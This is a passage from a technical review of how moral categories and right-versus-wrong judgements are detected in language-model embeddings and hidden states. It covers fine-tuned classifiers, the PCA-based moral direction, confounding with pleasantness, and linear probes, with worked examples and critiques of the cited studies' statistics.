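The claimed advantage of contextual embeddings across all four classifiers has one exception. On the McCurrie set, a classifier that uses the five most similar training vignettes reached 41.4% with the verb alone and 38.2% with Sentence-BERT. Even with logistic regression, contextual embeddings led by only 1.7 points on this set, or about one vignette. On the Clifford set they led by seven points, which is fewer than ten vignettes. The standard deviations in the paper don't help to judge these gaps, because they measure the spread between the four classifiers, not the uncertainty from having so few vignettes.

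The Chadwick set gives much stronger evidence that sentence context helps. Sentence-BERT outperformed the verb alone by 17.5 points on this set, or about 88 vignettes. The overall conclusion is therefore sound, but it rests mainly on this result.

### Negation and misleading words

Some of the errors that Xie and colleagues list are clear failures. The classifier labelled "Not offering service to someone who isn't dressed up to par" as charitable. This label fits the vignette's topic, giving or refusing help, but gets the direction wrong. The mistake about holding back snide comments, described earlier, is similar, although that vignette doesn't contain the word "not". Such reversals count the same as any other error when accuracy is calculated, but labelling a bad act as good is worse than confusing charitable with friendly.

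In other cases, a single word seems to have caused the error. The classifier put "A Hollywood star agrees with a foreign dictator's denunciation of the US" under authority instead of loyalty, probably because of "dictator". It put "A guy cheats his family out of their money and property" under fairness, but the official label is loyalty.

The second answer is defensible, since cheating is unfair whoever the victim is. In another vignette, a basketball player yells at his coaches. The classifier predicted care and the label is loyalty, but many people would choose authority. When a dataset allows only one label per vignette, a reasonable second choice counts as a mistake, so accuracy understates how much moral information the vectors contain.

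### Contrastive training

A frozen Sentence-BERT places sentences with similar general meanings near each other. Contrastive training can rearrange the vectors so that sentences with the same moral concern are close together. In *Morality is Non-Binary*, Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024) applied a contrastive method, SimCSE, to the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, which contains about 35,000 tweets on seven topics, such as Hurricane Sandy and Black Lives Matter. Annotators marked each tweet as non-moral or gave it one or more of ten labels, a virtue and a vice for each of the five foundations.

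Training works in small batches. The model encodes each text in the batch as a vector h and also encodes a partner text that should end up nearby, as h⁺. It computes the cosine similarity, written sim, between each text and every partner in the batch. The loss for text i is then:

loss_i = −log [ exp(sim(h_i, h_i⁺) / τ) / Σ_j exp(sim(h_i, h_j⁺) / τ) ]

The fraction compares the text's similarity to its own partner with its similarity to all partners in the batch. The loss is close to 0 when the text is far more similar to its own partner than to any other. The temperature τ sets how strongly the loss depends on the other partners most similar to the text. After each batch, the training program adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the loss.

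Suppose τ is 0.1 and a text has a similarity of 0.8 to its own partner and of 0.6 and 0.2 to two others. The fraction is e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁶ + e²) = 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If training lowers the 0.6 similarity to 0.3, the loss falls to 0.009. Lowering the 0.2 similarity would hardly change the loss, so training mostly separates texts that are wrongly close together.

The choice of partners affects what the vectors represent. In unsupervised training, each tweet's partner is the same tweet, encoded a second time with random parts of the network switched off. This needs no labels, but it pushes each tweet's vector away from those of all other tweets, including tweets about the same moral concern.

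In labelled training, each tweet was paired with a different tweet that had the same moral labels. Each pair also had a negative example, whose embedding was meant to move away from theirs. For half of the data, the negative had the opposite labels, so a tweet about harm and betrayal got a negative about care and loyalty. This taught the model to separate vices from virtues. For the other half, the negative came from other foundations, such as cheating or purity, which taught the model to separate one moral concern from another.

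Moral categories formed clear clusters after labelled training but no visible ones after unsupervised training. Among tweets held out from the labelled training, the average similarity was 0.75 between two care tweets and 0.08 between a care tweet and a cheating tweet. Vices were less distinct, with an average of 0.47 between two degradation tweets and 0.40 between a degradation tweet and a subversion tweet.

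Park and colleagues also grouped the words of a separate moral dictionary into ten clusters by their vectors. They measured purity, the share of words that belong to the most common category in their cluster. Purity was 0.71 after labelled training, 0.56 for an off-the-shelf SimCSE model and 0.45 after unsupervised training. Some of what the model learned from tweets therefore carries over to single words.

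The clusters still reflect topic as well as morality. Care and purity tweets were fairly close, at 0.50, although the training did not aim to bring them together. Many tweets in both categories mentioned God, especially those about relief after Hurricane Sandy. Betrayal and subversion tweets shared the words "Obama" and "protest". The held-out tweets covered the same seven topics as the training tweets, so testing on them does not measure how well the arrangement would work for descriptions of everyday situations.

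### MoralBERT

Fine-tuning can also train a model to name the moral category directly. For *MoralBERT* (2024), Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues fine-tuned a 110-million-parameter version of BERT on 20,628 tweets, 13,995 Reddit posts and 1,509 Facebook posts about vaccination. They trained a separate yes-or-no model for each virtue and vice. Most posts had no moral label, so they gave more weight to mistakes on the rarer moral posts. The Reddit labels did not distinguish virtue from vice, so the team inferred the distinction with a program that scores how positive or negative a text sounds. A model trained on such labels may partly learn tone, and could then misclassify an angry defence of a virtue.

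The team also built a version meant to ignore differences between platforms. It has a second classifier that predicts the platform from the post's vector. During training, the program reverses this classifier's correction signal before it reaches the shared layers, so these layers change in ways that make the platform harder to identify. The team hoped this would preserve features common to all three platforms.

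MoralBERT's main measure was F1, which suits rare categories better than accuracy does. It combines precision P, the share of the program's positive answers that are right, with recall R, the share of true cases that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A program that finds 60% of the posts about care and is right in 40% of the cases that it flags scores 0.48.

| Method | F1, same platforms | F1, new platform |
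|---|---|---|
| MoralBERT | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| MoralBERT, platform-independent version | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4, prompted without examples | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Moral dictionary | 0.26 | – |
| Word2vec with a standard classifier | 0.16 | – |

To test MoralBERT on a new platform, the team trained it only on tweets and Reddit posts, then evaluated it on Facebook posts. Its score fell by half, and it no longer outperformed GPT-4. The Facebook posts were a hard test because the annotators agreed only moderately with one another and all the posts concerned vaccination. The platform-independent version scored only two points higher.

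All these systems are now mainly of historical interest. Later work used larger models and tested them on more kinds of text, but the models still performed worse on new material.

### Transfer to new kinds of text since 2025

Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT, and measured its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the classifier scores a random text with the label above a random text without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On tweets, the AUC was between 0.87 and 0.91 for the five moral foundations when the training data included other tweets. When the model was trained on Reddit alone, the AUC fell to between 0.71 and 0.81, and loyalty scored lowest.

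The widest recent comparison is by Fu and Rizoiu (2026), in *Less Is Moral*, who built a classifier called CHARM. It is a fine-tuned Llama model with eight billion parameters, trained on tweets, Reddit comments and news. It also learns which words human annotators relied on, whether a text contains hate speech, and how it scores on seven types of cooperation, such as reciprocity and helping family. These are its F1 scores, and those of four other systems, on Reddit comments and on the Moral Foundations Vignettes:

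| System | Reddit comments | Vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| CHARM (fine-tuned Llama) | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Mformer (fine-tuned RoBERTa) | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| MoralBERT (fine-tuned BERT) | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| MoVa (prompted generative model) | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 32B (prompted generative model) | 0.40 | 0.79 |

CHARM and Mformer were trained on other comments from the same Reddit collection. F1 depends on how common each category is, so the two columns are not directly comparable, but the models can be ranked within each column. The prompted models came last on Reddit and first on the vignettes. Fu and Rizoiu suggest that fine-tuning adapted CHARM to opinionated social media and news, which differ from the vignettes in content.

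CHARM's yes-or-no answers on the vignettes were worse than Qwen's, but it ranked the vignettes about as well, with an AUC of 0.89 compared with Qwen's 0.88. A likely reason is that CHARM's threshold for answering "yes" suited its training data but not the vignettes. A researcher could correct part of this by using a few labelled vignettes to choose a new threshold.

More fine-tuning data helps only to a limited extent. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 50 to 30,000 labelled texts and tested it on four new kinds of text. With 50 or 300 examples, the fine-tuned model often did worse than the same model with only a prompt, especially on loyalty and sanctity. Even with 30,000 examples, it did worse in 12 of 20 comparisons.

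### Similar words and similar morals

*Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a deeper reason for the poor transfer. Language models learn meaning from which words occur together (distributional semantics), but moral meaning often depends on what a text leaves unsaid (pragmatics). The paper's example is a pair of situations from Social Chemistry 101, "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed". Both are labelled "authority", but they share almost no vocabulary or subject matter. A classifier has to give the same label to vectors that lie far apart, and it may learn to do this only for situations that resemble its training examples.

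To test this, they fine-tuned BERT on 7,500 examples and compared its predictions of moral foundations with its predictions of sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative). Accuracy on new examples was far below accuracy on the training data for moral foundations, but only slightly below it for sentiment. They then reduced the moral task to two categories and increased the training data step by step from 1,000 to 210,000 examples. Accuracy on new situations did not improve for Social Chemistry 101 and improved only slightly for a collection of chatbot conversations, but accuracy on sentiment kept rising.

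They also fine-tuned two generative models to state a moral rule or verdict for a situation. For each test situation, they ranked a sample of training examples by how similar their hidden states were to its own, favouring examples the model had learned well. In 91% to 99.8% of cases, the model assigned a higher probability to the answers from the more similar half than to those from the less similar half.

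The comparison with sentiment is good evidence that moral categories are harder to generalise, but it does not show why. Any classifier that works with vectors tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so we would expect the last result in other tasks too. The labels may also be inconsistent. If annotators disagree about whether hiding drug use from one's mother concerns authority, more examples with the same disagreement will not raise accuracy much. Liu and colleagues argue that the task is not too hard, since training accuracy on short moral rules came close to 100%, but large networks can also reach high training accuracy by memorising inconsistent labels.

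In a follow-up, *Pragmatic Inference for Moral Reasoning Acquisition*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) supplied the missing context in words. They had one model write out the action, its consequence and the link to a moral foundation, then fine-tuned small Llama models on these steps. With 5,000 examples, the smallest model's average accuracy in naming foundations rose from 0.57 to 0.85. This gain is hard to interpret because the model that wrote the steps had the correct foundations in its prompt. The paper describes the steps as part of the classifier's input, and if the test inputs contained them too, they would have revealed the correct foundations.

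### Labels that change the ranking

The apparent difference between systems depends partly on how researchers combine the annotators' answers. When Skórski and Landowska compared prompted models with DeBERTa, they counted a foundation as present if any annotator had marked it. Under this rule, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 70% of the Reddit comments about sanctity, and DeBERTa beat all the prompted models.

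A month later, Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, estimated each annotator's reliability and used it to calculate the most probable label. Against these labels, Claude missed only 8% of the sanctity comments, and the generative models typically ranked among the top quarter of annotators. This method treats the language model as one more annotator, so its answers influence the labels it is scored against. That probably inflates its score somewhat, while the earlier rule penalises it for missing anything that a single annotator saw.

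*Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) describes a classifier with shared text embeddings and an additional layer that learns how each annotator interprets moral content. It predicted individual annotations substantially better than a classifier trained on combined labels, which can look accurate while hiding disagreement among annotators. If the individual answers are available for a set like Clifford's, this kind of classifier could predict that most people see cheating one's family as disloyal and others see it as unfair.

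### Choosing a model

A frozen encoder is the best starting point when a researcher has about a hundred labelled vignettes or wants to know what existing vectors contain. It takes little compute, but its vectors reflect general meaning and can mix moral goodness with other kinds of goodness. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.58 between the directions for moral goodness and grammatical correctness in OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. A classifier trained on such vectors could partly respond to how well a vignette is written, so the vignettes in every category should be equally well written.

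Fine-tuning an encoder makes sense when the researcher has thousands of labelled texts of the same kind as those to be classified. It did best on tweets and Reddit comments, and a small model costs little to run on millions of posts. A model fine-tuned on social media is a poor choice for vignettes unless the researcher at least resets its thresholds.

A prompted generative model is the better option for new kinds of text with few labels, and it can also handle categories that its user has no training data for. GPT-4o-mini with MoVa's prompt identified liberty violations in the vignettes with one error and an F1 of 0.97. Chen and colleagues found that asking about all foundations in one prompt works better than asking about each separately. On Reddit comments, this raised the F1 for authority from 0.21 to 0.43.

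The generative models in these studies are one or two generations old, so current models may do better. But current models may also have memorised the Moral Foundations Vignettes, so a fair comparison with a classifier on frozen embeddings needs newly written vignettes.

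## Scoring right and wrong along one direction

*Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021) proposed judging whether an act is right or wrong, instead of assigning it a moral category, by its position along a single line through a model's vector space. This line, called the MoralDirection, is the direction along which the vectors for a list of actions differ most. Positions along it agreed fairly well with people's opinions. The method takes little compute and can score any sentence, but it assumes that the largest axis of variation is a moral one.

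An earlier method from the same group embedded a question such as "Should I kill?" and two possible answers, one for yes and one for no. The score was the question's cosine similarity to the "yes" answer minus its similarity to the "no" answer. This worked for single verbs, but it required a question and a pair of answers for every item scored.

### Principal component analysis

The newer method starts from a list of 64 verbs (54 according to the paper's methods section), such as "murder", "lie", "eat" and "congratulate". The researchers put each verb into ten question templates, including "Should I …?", "Is it polite to …?" and "Is it good behaviour to …?". They embedded the questions with a Sentence-BERT model and averaged the ten vectors for each verb.

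They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to find the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Let x_i be the vector of action i, x̄ the mean of all the vectors and n the number of actions. The first principal component is the vector m of length 1 that maximises the variance of the projections:

variance(m) = (1/n) Σ (m · (x_i − x̄))²

The second component does the same among directions at right angles to the first, and so on. The moral score of a new phrase with vector u is its projection on the first component:

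score(u) = u · m

The researchers divided all scores by the largest absolute score, that of "kill people", so that scores run from −1 to 1.

Suppose each vector has two numbers and the list has four actions: murder at (−4, −3), comfort at (4, 3), eat at (−1.5, 2) and travel at (1.5, −2). Their mean is (0, 0), and the first component is m = (0.8, 0.6). Murder scores −5 on this component, comfort scores 5, and eat and travel both score 0. The squared scores add up to 50 and the squared lengths of the vectors add up to 62.5, so the component explains 80% of the variance. If "steal" has the vector (−3, −1), its score is −3, or −0.6 after dividing by 5.

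Replacing murder and comfort with two milder actions, interrupt at (−1.2, −0.9) and greet at (1.2, 0.9), changes the first component to (−0.6, 0.8), because eat and travel now differ more than interrupt and greet do. This component explains 74% of the variance, but murder and comfort both score 0 on it. Explaining a large share of the variance therefore doesn't show that a component is moral. PCA also doesn't determine which end of a component is good. Since m and −m fit the data equally well, a researcher has to choose the sign.

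### Agreement with people

To test the scores, Schramowski and colleagues put 117 yes-or-no questions, such as "Should I steal money?", to 29 people at a university in Darmstadt and 234 online participants from ten countries. They rescaled the answers so that −1 means everyone said no and 1 means everyone said yes. The correlation with the vector scores was 0.78 for the Darmstadt group and 0.79 for the online group. Older embeddings gave lower correlations, and the correlation was weak for averaged GloVe vectors.

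The first component explained 25.64% of the variance, which the paper wrongly calls the majority. Better evidence for the component is that the second and third had almost no correlation with the human scores (0.03 and −0.01).

The researchers also tested the direction on 966 commonsense pairs from ETHICS in which the two sentences differ by a small edit. In one pair, somebody shoots at a paper target in one sentence and at a person in the other. The better act got the higher score in 84% of the pairs, against 50% for guessing, although the direction had never been fitted to ETHICS. This is more impressive than the correlations, because the two sentences in a pair share most of their words. In many pairs, though, the edit adds or removes a word with strong associations.

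### When context changes the verdict

Of the 117 questions, 82 added context to a verb that also appeared alone, as "kill time" does to "kill". The researchers calculated the absolute difference between the Darmstadt group's score for each of these phrases and its score for the verb alone. The differences were significantly greater than zero (Wilcoxon signed-rank test, p < 0.001), and the researchers concluded that context changes moral judgements.

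The conclusion is right, but the test hardly supports it. A Wilcoxon test ranks differences by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones. Absolute differences cannot be negative, so the statistic always takes its maximum value, which for 67 nonzero differences is the reported 2,278. Small random differences between the answers of 29 people would have given the same p-value.

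The scores themselves are much better evidence. Only about 5% of the Darmstadt group said yes to killing, but about 65% said yes to killing time. The table compares some of these changes with the vector scores:

| Phrase | Vector score | Darmstadt group | Online group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
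| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Having a gun | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Having a gun to hunt animals | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

The vector score followed the change for "killing time" and "helping a thief", but "helping old people" scored well below "helping". Self-defence made having a gun more acceptable to both groups but lowered its vector score, perhaps because "defend" tends to appear in texts about violence. This kind of failure matters most for moral judgement, since an excuse often mentions the danger that justifies the act.

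The paper's main table has 16 phrases that add context to another phrase in the table. Across these, the change in vector score correlates at 0.76 with the change in the Darmstadt group's score and at 0.71 with the change in the online group's. Both correlations drop to about 0.4 without the three phrases about killing time, helping a thief and eating humans. The direction therefore tracked large changes of meaning but was unreliable for smaller ones, at least among the examples the researchers chose to print.

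### The choice of actions

As in the two-number example, the first component depends on the list of actions. Schramowski and colleagues tested this by replacing their verbs three times, each time with 64 chosen at random from the thousand most common English verbs. The correlation with human scores fell from 0.78 to 0.64, 0.60 and −0.01. The list that gave −0.01 contained "kill" and "defend", but most of its verbs were like "telephone", "knit" and "evaluate".

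When Schramowski and colleagues used a different list of clearly good and bad verbs, the new first principal component correlated at 0.92 with the original one. The result is stable as long as the list contains many actions at both moral extremes. They chose their actions from the verbs that their earlier method had scored as very positive or very negative, and added some neutral ones. PCA uses no labels, but this selection provides much of the information that labels would.

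The type of embedding matters just as much. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022) applied the method to English, Arabic, Czech, German and Mandarin Chinese, after translating the verbs and templates by machine. The researchers used XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT, and a separate model for each language. They first took the mean of each model's token vectors, then trained the models on pairs of sentences in the way that Sentence-BERT was trained, and compared both versions with the online group's answers:

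| Model | English | Arabic | Czech | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, mean of token vectors | −0.30 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| XLM-R after sentence training | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| One-language models, mean of token vectors | −0.13 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| One-language models after sentence training | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

Before the sentence training, most of the correlations were close to zero. The models may already have encoded the moral information, but not along their largest axis of variation. This weakens the claim that pre-training alone gives a model a moral direction of this kind.

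The high correlations after training also don't show that the models captured the morals of five cultures. The online participants answered in English, and none came from China, the Czech Republic or an Arabic-speaking country. A Czech score that matches their answers may only reflect the opinions of British, Indian and Brazilian participants.

### Misleading words in five languages

The multilingual study then scored film subtitles that exist in both English and either German or Czech. If two sentences mean the same thing, a large gap between their scores suggests a cultural difference or an error. The researchers inspected the 500 pairs with the largest gaps for each comparison of models, and most of the gaps looked like errors. Because these pairs were chosen for their large gaps, they can illustrate what goes wrong but can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

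Many errors came from single words. "Traitors … like you!" scored 0.72 in English with XLM-R, probably because "like you" sounds friendly, while the German version scored −0.39. "They're dying to meet you" scored −0.31, but 0.73 with the separate English model.

Ambiguity caused more errors when one model handled several languages. XLM-R gave the German phrase "Pures Gift" ("pure poison") a score of 0.65, presumably because of the English word "gift". The separate German model gave it −0.61. XLM-R also gave positive scores to Czech sentences containing "vrah" (murderer), which resembles the Russian word for doctor. Some errors had no obvious explanation, such as the score of 0.90 for "Ich erwürg dich!" ("I'll strangle you!").

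Negation was a problem when the researchers scored statements from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a survey of people's moral concerns. They had to remove words such as "not", "never" and "a lack of" from some statements and reverse the sign of the score, and they reworded other statements that contained strongly negative words. Even then, no model reproduced the pattern of average answers in any of the four countries with data. The comparison is a little unfair to the method, because part of the questionnaire measures how much a concern matters to someone, which a score on a line from bad to good can't represent.

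### Morality or pleasantness

Some of the subtitles raise a more basic doubt about whether the direction measures morality or pleasantness, which psychologists call valence. Poison is not an act, and being eager to meet someone is pleasant but hardly virtuous. The researchers themselves thought a neutral score would be most correct for "They're dying to meet you". The verbs that Schramowski and colleagues used raise the same doubt, because "relax", "enjoy" and "cuddle" differ from "murder" and "torture" in pleasantness as well as morality.

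*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and colleagues, 2024) applied PCA to embeddings of about 14,000 training pairs of scenarios from ETHICS and kept between 1 and 300 principal components. A logistic regression on these components then predicted which scenario in a pair was more pleasant, such as eating a sour apple or eating a laundry detergent pod. With one component, the regression only has to learn which end is pleasant and where to put the threshold.

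| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, first component only | 73.9% |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned on the training pairs | 74.6% |
| Best result with 300 components | 81.8% |
| GPT-4 with advanced prompting, from a separate study | 88% |

A single component did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT, and its improvement over guessing was three quarters that of the best 300-component classifier. But the 73.9% is a favourable example from tests of 14 models, five prompts and two ways of comparing scenarios. With 300 components, larger models did at least as well as smaller ones in the same family, though with only the first component they were sometimes less accurate, as among the DeBERTa models.

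Freire and colleagues describe the result as evidence that embeddings capture human wellbeing. It is also a reason for caution about moral directions, because the largest axis of variation in a set of everyday scenarios can follow pleasantness closely even though the people in them usually do nothing right or wrong. The researchers point out that the dataset contributed to the result, since its scenarios had been written to differ in pleasantness.

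To separate morality from pleasantness, a test needs situations in which the two come apart:

| | Pleasant | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|
| Right | A girl sings to her grandfather on his birthday | A nurse cleans a stranger's infected wound |
| Wrong | A man enjoys a holiday paid for with stolen charity money | A man kicks a sick dog |

A moral direction should separate the rows, and a pleasantness direction should separate the columns. With enough situations of each kind, people can rate both qualities, and a researcher can calculate how closely the vector score follows morality when pleasantness is held constant. This is the partial correlation. If r_sm is the correlation between score and morality, r_sp between score and pleasantness, and r_mp between morality and pleasantness, then:

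partial r = (r_sm − r_sp × r_mp) / √((1 − r_sp²)(1 − r_mp²))

Suppose the score correlates at 0.79 with morality and 0.80 with pleasantness, and the two ratings correlate at 0.90. The partial correlation between the score and morality, controlling for pleasantness, is (0.79 − 0.72) / √(0.36 × 0.19) = 0.27. A correlation as high as the one Schramowski and colleagues found could therefore be mostly due to pleasantness. They collected no pleasantness ratings, so we can't check this with their data.

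### Newer models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 look for similar directions in the hidden states of generative models. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) asked models whether they supported statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option". They applied PCA to the hidden state of the last token before the answer. In Qwen2.5-14B, the first component explained 26.3% of the variance, about the same share as in BERT, and correlated at 0.89 with the model's choice.

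This component was not specific to morality. Lu and colleagues had the model classify words such as "gain" and "loss" as positive or negative, and found the first component of those hidden states. Projections on the two components correlated at 0.964. They did the same with statements about the alphabet, such as "a" comes before "b", and the correlation was 0.995. Steering the model along the original component also changed its answers about the sentiment of news headlines. This happened in all eight models they tested, which had 3 to 72 billion parameters.

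Lu and colleagues conclude that the models represent what is good and what is true on a shared axis. A more modest reading is that the axis represents agreement, or preparation to give a positive answer, since they took the hidden states just before the model replied. The two correlations also overstate the similarity somewhat, because true and false statements form two clear groups, and any two axes that separate the groups will correlate strongly. On either reading, the largest axis in a set of value judgements is unlikely to be purely moral.

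Pleasantness also has a large axis of its own. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) applied PCA to vectors for different emotions in two open models, Apertus and Gemma. At the best layer, the first component, the direction along which the vectors varied most, correlated at 0.72 to 0.83 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. This direction was not consistent across layers, so a direction found at one layer may mean little at another. It also depended on which stories the researchers had used to obtain the emotion vectors.

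A model's moral verdicts can nevertheless depart from how pleasant a situation is. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that remorse, an unpleasant emotion, made models rate behaviour as considerably more acceptable. The study measured the models' answers, not their vectors, but sentences about remorse would be useful for testing a moral direction.

*Value Entanglement* finds a direction by subtracting the average vector of 48 bad acts from that of 48 good ones, which avoids the problem of the largest axis. Projections onto this direction correlated with the human ratings of the 464 scenarios that Dillion and colleagues had used, and showed no significant correlation with unrelated qualities such as the size of animals. Reversing each hidden state's component along the direction while Qwen2.5-7B rated scenarios lowered the correlation between its ratings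 and people's from 0.92 to as low as 0.68. Removing the component had no reliable effect, and the researchers could not explain why.

Moral content affected scores on the grammar direction, but in Qwen2.5-7B, at the layer where the moral and grammar scores were most alike, grammatical errors had no significant effect on the moral scores. Bad grammar therefore distorts moral scores less than the similarity of the two directions suggests.

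The same study comes closest so far to controlling for pleasantness. The researchers wrote 17 morally neutral scenes, from stepping out into the first warm day after winter to finding a rotting rat behind a cupboard, and had models rate their pleasantness along with their grammar or the price of an object in the scene. Pleasantness correlated with these other ratings at 0.28 on average, compared with 0.48 for morality in the original sentences, so pleasantness alone doesn't explain moral content's influence on the models' ratings.

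They also tried to vary morality and pleasantness separately by adding pleasant clauses to immoral acts and unpleasant ones to moral acts. In ratings by Claude Opus 4.8, the two qualities had a correlation of 1.00 in the original sentences, and the additions only lowered it to 0.57 in one set and 0.67 in the other. Reblitz-Richardson found that directions for different moral foundations overlap far more than those for matched non-moral concepts, and likewise names a pleasantness control as the main remaining test.

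The neutral scenes would make a simple first check for any new moral direction. Finding a dead rat is unpleasant but not wrong, so if that scene scores far below the warm day, the direction is at least partly measuring pleasantness.

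## Finding moral categories inside large language models

A single scale from bad to good cannot show whether a model distinguishes cruelty from disloyalty, so researchers look for a separate direction for each moral foundation in the hidden states of generative models. Yu and colleagues (2026) and Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found such directions. However, in *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*, Li, Teng and Wang (2026) examined 23 models and concluded that they fail to represent moral distinctions. The studies measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

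### Contrast texts, tokens and formulas

The direction found for care depends on what the researcher contrasts care with. Yu and colleagues mainly contrasted all five foundations with the same set of "social norms" vignettes, which concern convention rather than morality. Reblitz-Richardson paired each moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic.

A shared contrast set can make directions look alike even when the categories have nothing in common. Suppose that the average vectors for care (c), loyalty (l) and neutral texts (n) all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Subtracting the neutral average from the other two gives directions with this dot product:

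(c − n) · (l − n) = c·l − c·n − n·l + n·n = 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1

Each difference has length √2, so the cosine between them is 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5. This similarity comes entirely from subtracting the same neutral average. Reblitz-Richardson deliberately produced this effect with six non-moral categories and one pool of 40 neutral sentences, and measured a mean cosine of 0.53.

Both pooling rules have drawbacks, and neither is clearly better. The last-token vector that Yu and colleagues used also helps the model predict the next word, while Reblitz-Richardson's average gives "the" as much weight as "betrays".

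If A is the set of texts about a foundation, B is the contrast set, and h̄ is the average hidden state of a set at one layer, the difference of means is:

v = (h̄_A − h̄_B) / |h̄_A − h̄_B|

A linear probe with weights w and constant b instead gives the probability p that a text with hidden state h belongs to A:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

A linear classifier with weights w has the direction w / |w|. This differs from the direction given by the difference of means when some coordinates are noisier than others. Suppose the group means differ by 2 in each of two coordinates, but the variance within each group is 4 in the first and 1 in the second. Scaled to length 1, the difference of means is (0.71, 0.71). If the coordinates vary independently and follow bell curves, the best linear classifier divides each difference by its variance, giving (0.5, 2), or (0.24, 0.97) after scaling, so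 it relies mostly on the less noisy coordinate.

In Reblitz-Richardson's data, the directions found by probes and by the difference of means had a cosine similarity of about 0.7. The difference of means kept more of what all the moral sentences had in common. At the first layer, the foundation directions had a mean cosine similarity with one another of 0.41 with this method and 0.22 with probes. A third method, principal component analysis of the differences within pairs, failed. Its first component explained only 8% to 11% of the variance and classified sentences poorly.

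### Choosing a layer

Probe accuracy is little help in choosing a layer. Reblitz-Richardson's probes classified 94% to 100% of the test sentences correctly even at the first layer of a small model. Hidden states at that depth still depend mostly on individual words, so the probes may have identified the moral sentences by vocabulary alone. The stability of the probes' directions was a more useful guide. When Reblitz-Richardson retrained the probes on resampled data, the new directions had a cosine above 0.8 with the originals at nearly all of the last ten layers, but usually below 0.8 at the first six.

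Comparisons between layers can also mislead because hidden state vectors tend to get longer with depth, which increases the distances between groups. Yu and colleagues corrected for this by dividing distances by the standard deviation within groups. A similar correction changed one of Reblitz-Richardson's results. One model's probes seemed to tolerate 2.3 times as much random noise as another's, but the ratio fell to 1.2 once the noise was proportional to the size of each layer's vectors.

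Many researchers look for moral categories in a model's middle layers. *The Straight and Narrow* (2026) trained probes on English and Chinese text and found moral representations there that the two languages partly share. This is some evidence that such probes detect more than English vocabulary.

### Five foundations in 14 models

Yu and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of seven Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. A base model has only learned to predict text, and instruction tuning trains it further to follow requests.

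The team started from the Moral Foundations Vignettes and had GPT-5-mini write more, until each foundation and the social norms had between 216 and 242 vignettes. Experts reviewed the new ones. In a survey, 39 people rated the original vignettes at 3.45 out of 5 for wrongness and the new ones at 3.31, close enough to count as equivalent under the team's criterion. These ratings don't confirm that each new vignette belongs to its foundation, so the classification depends on the expert review.

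The researchers computed a difference-of-means direction for each foundation at every layer, then projected human-labelled Reddit posts onto it. They compared posts about that foundation with non-moral posts using the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one group's scores would have to move to match the other group's distribution. This distance was between 0.16 and 0.71 within-group standard deviations for all 35 combinations of base model and foundation. Authority was the easiest foundation to detect and loyalty the hardest.

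These separations are modest, with a median AUC of 0.61 for authority and 0.56 for loyalty, where guessing would give 0.5. By comparison, the fine-tuned DeBERTa described earlier reached 0.71 to 0.81 on tweets after training only on Reddit comments. But the directions came from short vignettes and were never fitted to Reddit data, so any transfer is informative.

The result of 35 out of 35 is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers chose the best layer for each combination using the same posts they tested it on, and excluded layers where the two groups were in the wrong order. Averaged over the foundations, the groups were in the wrong order at 33% of layers in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 4% in the instruction-tuned version. Choosing the layer on half of the posts and testing it on the other half would give a fairer estimate.

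Separating each foundation from non-moral text does not show that the five directions differ. A single direction for moral content could pass all five tests if the researchers had found that same direction each time.

The base models already separate the moral foundations to some degree, so this separation cannot originate in instruction tuning. Instruction tuning does change how clearly the hidden states separate the foundations. It increased separation for care by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B and decreased separation for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B.

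### Sparse autoencoders

A direction for care may combine several narrower concepts, such as physical pain and emotional distress. A sparse autoencoder can help to separate them. This is a small network that learns to rebuild a hidden state x from a few items in a long list of directions, called features:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M + b

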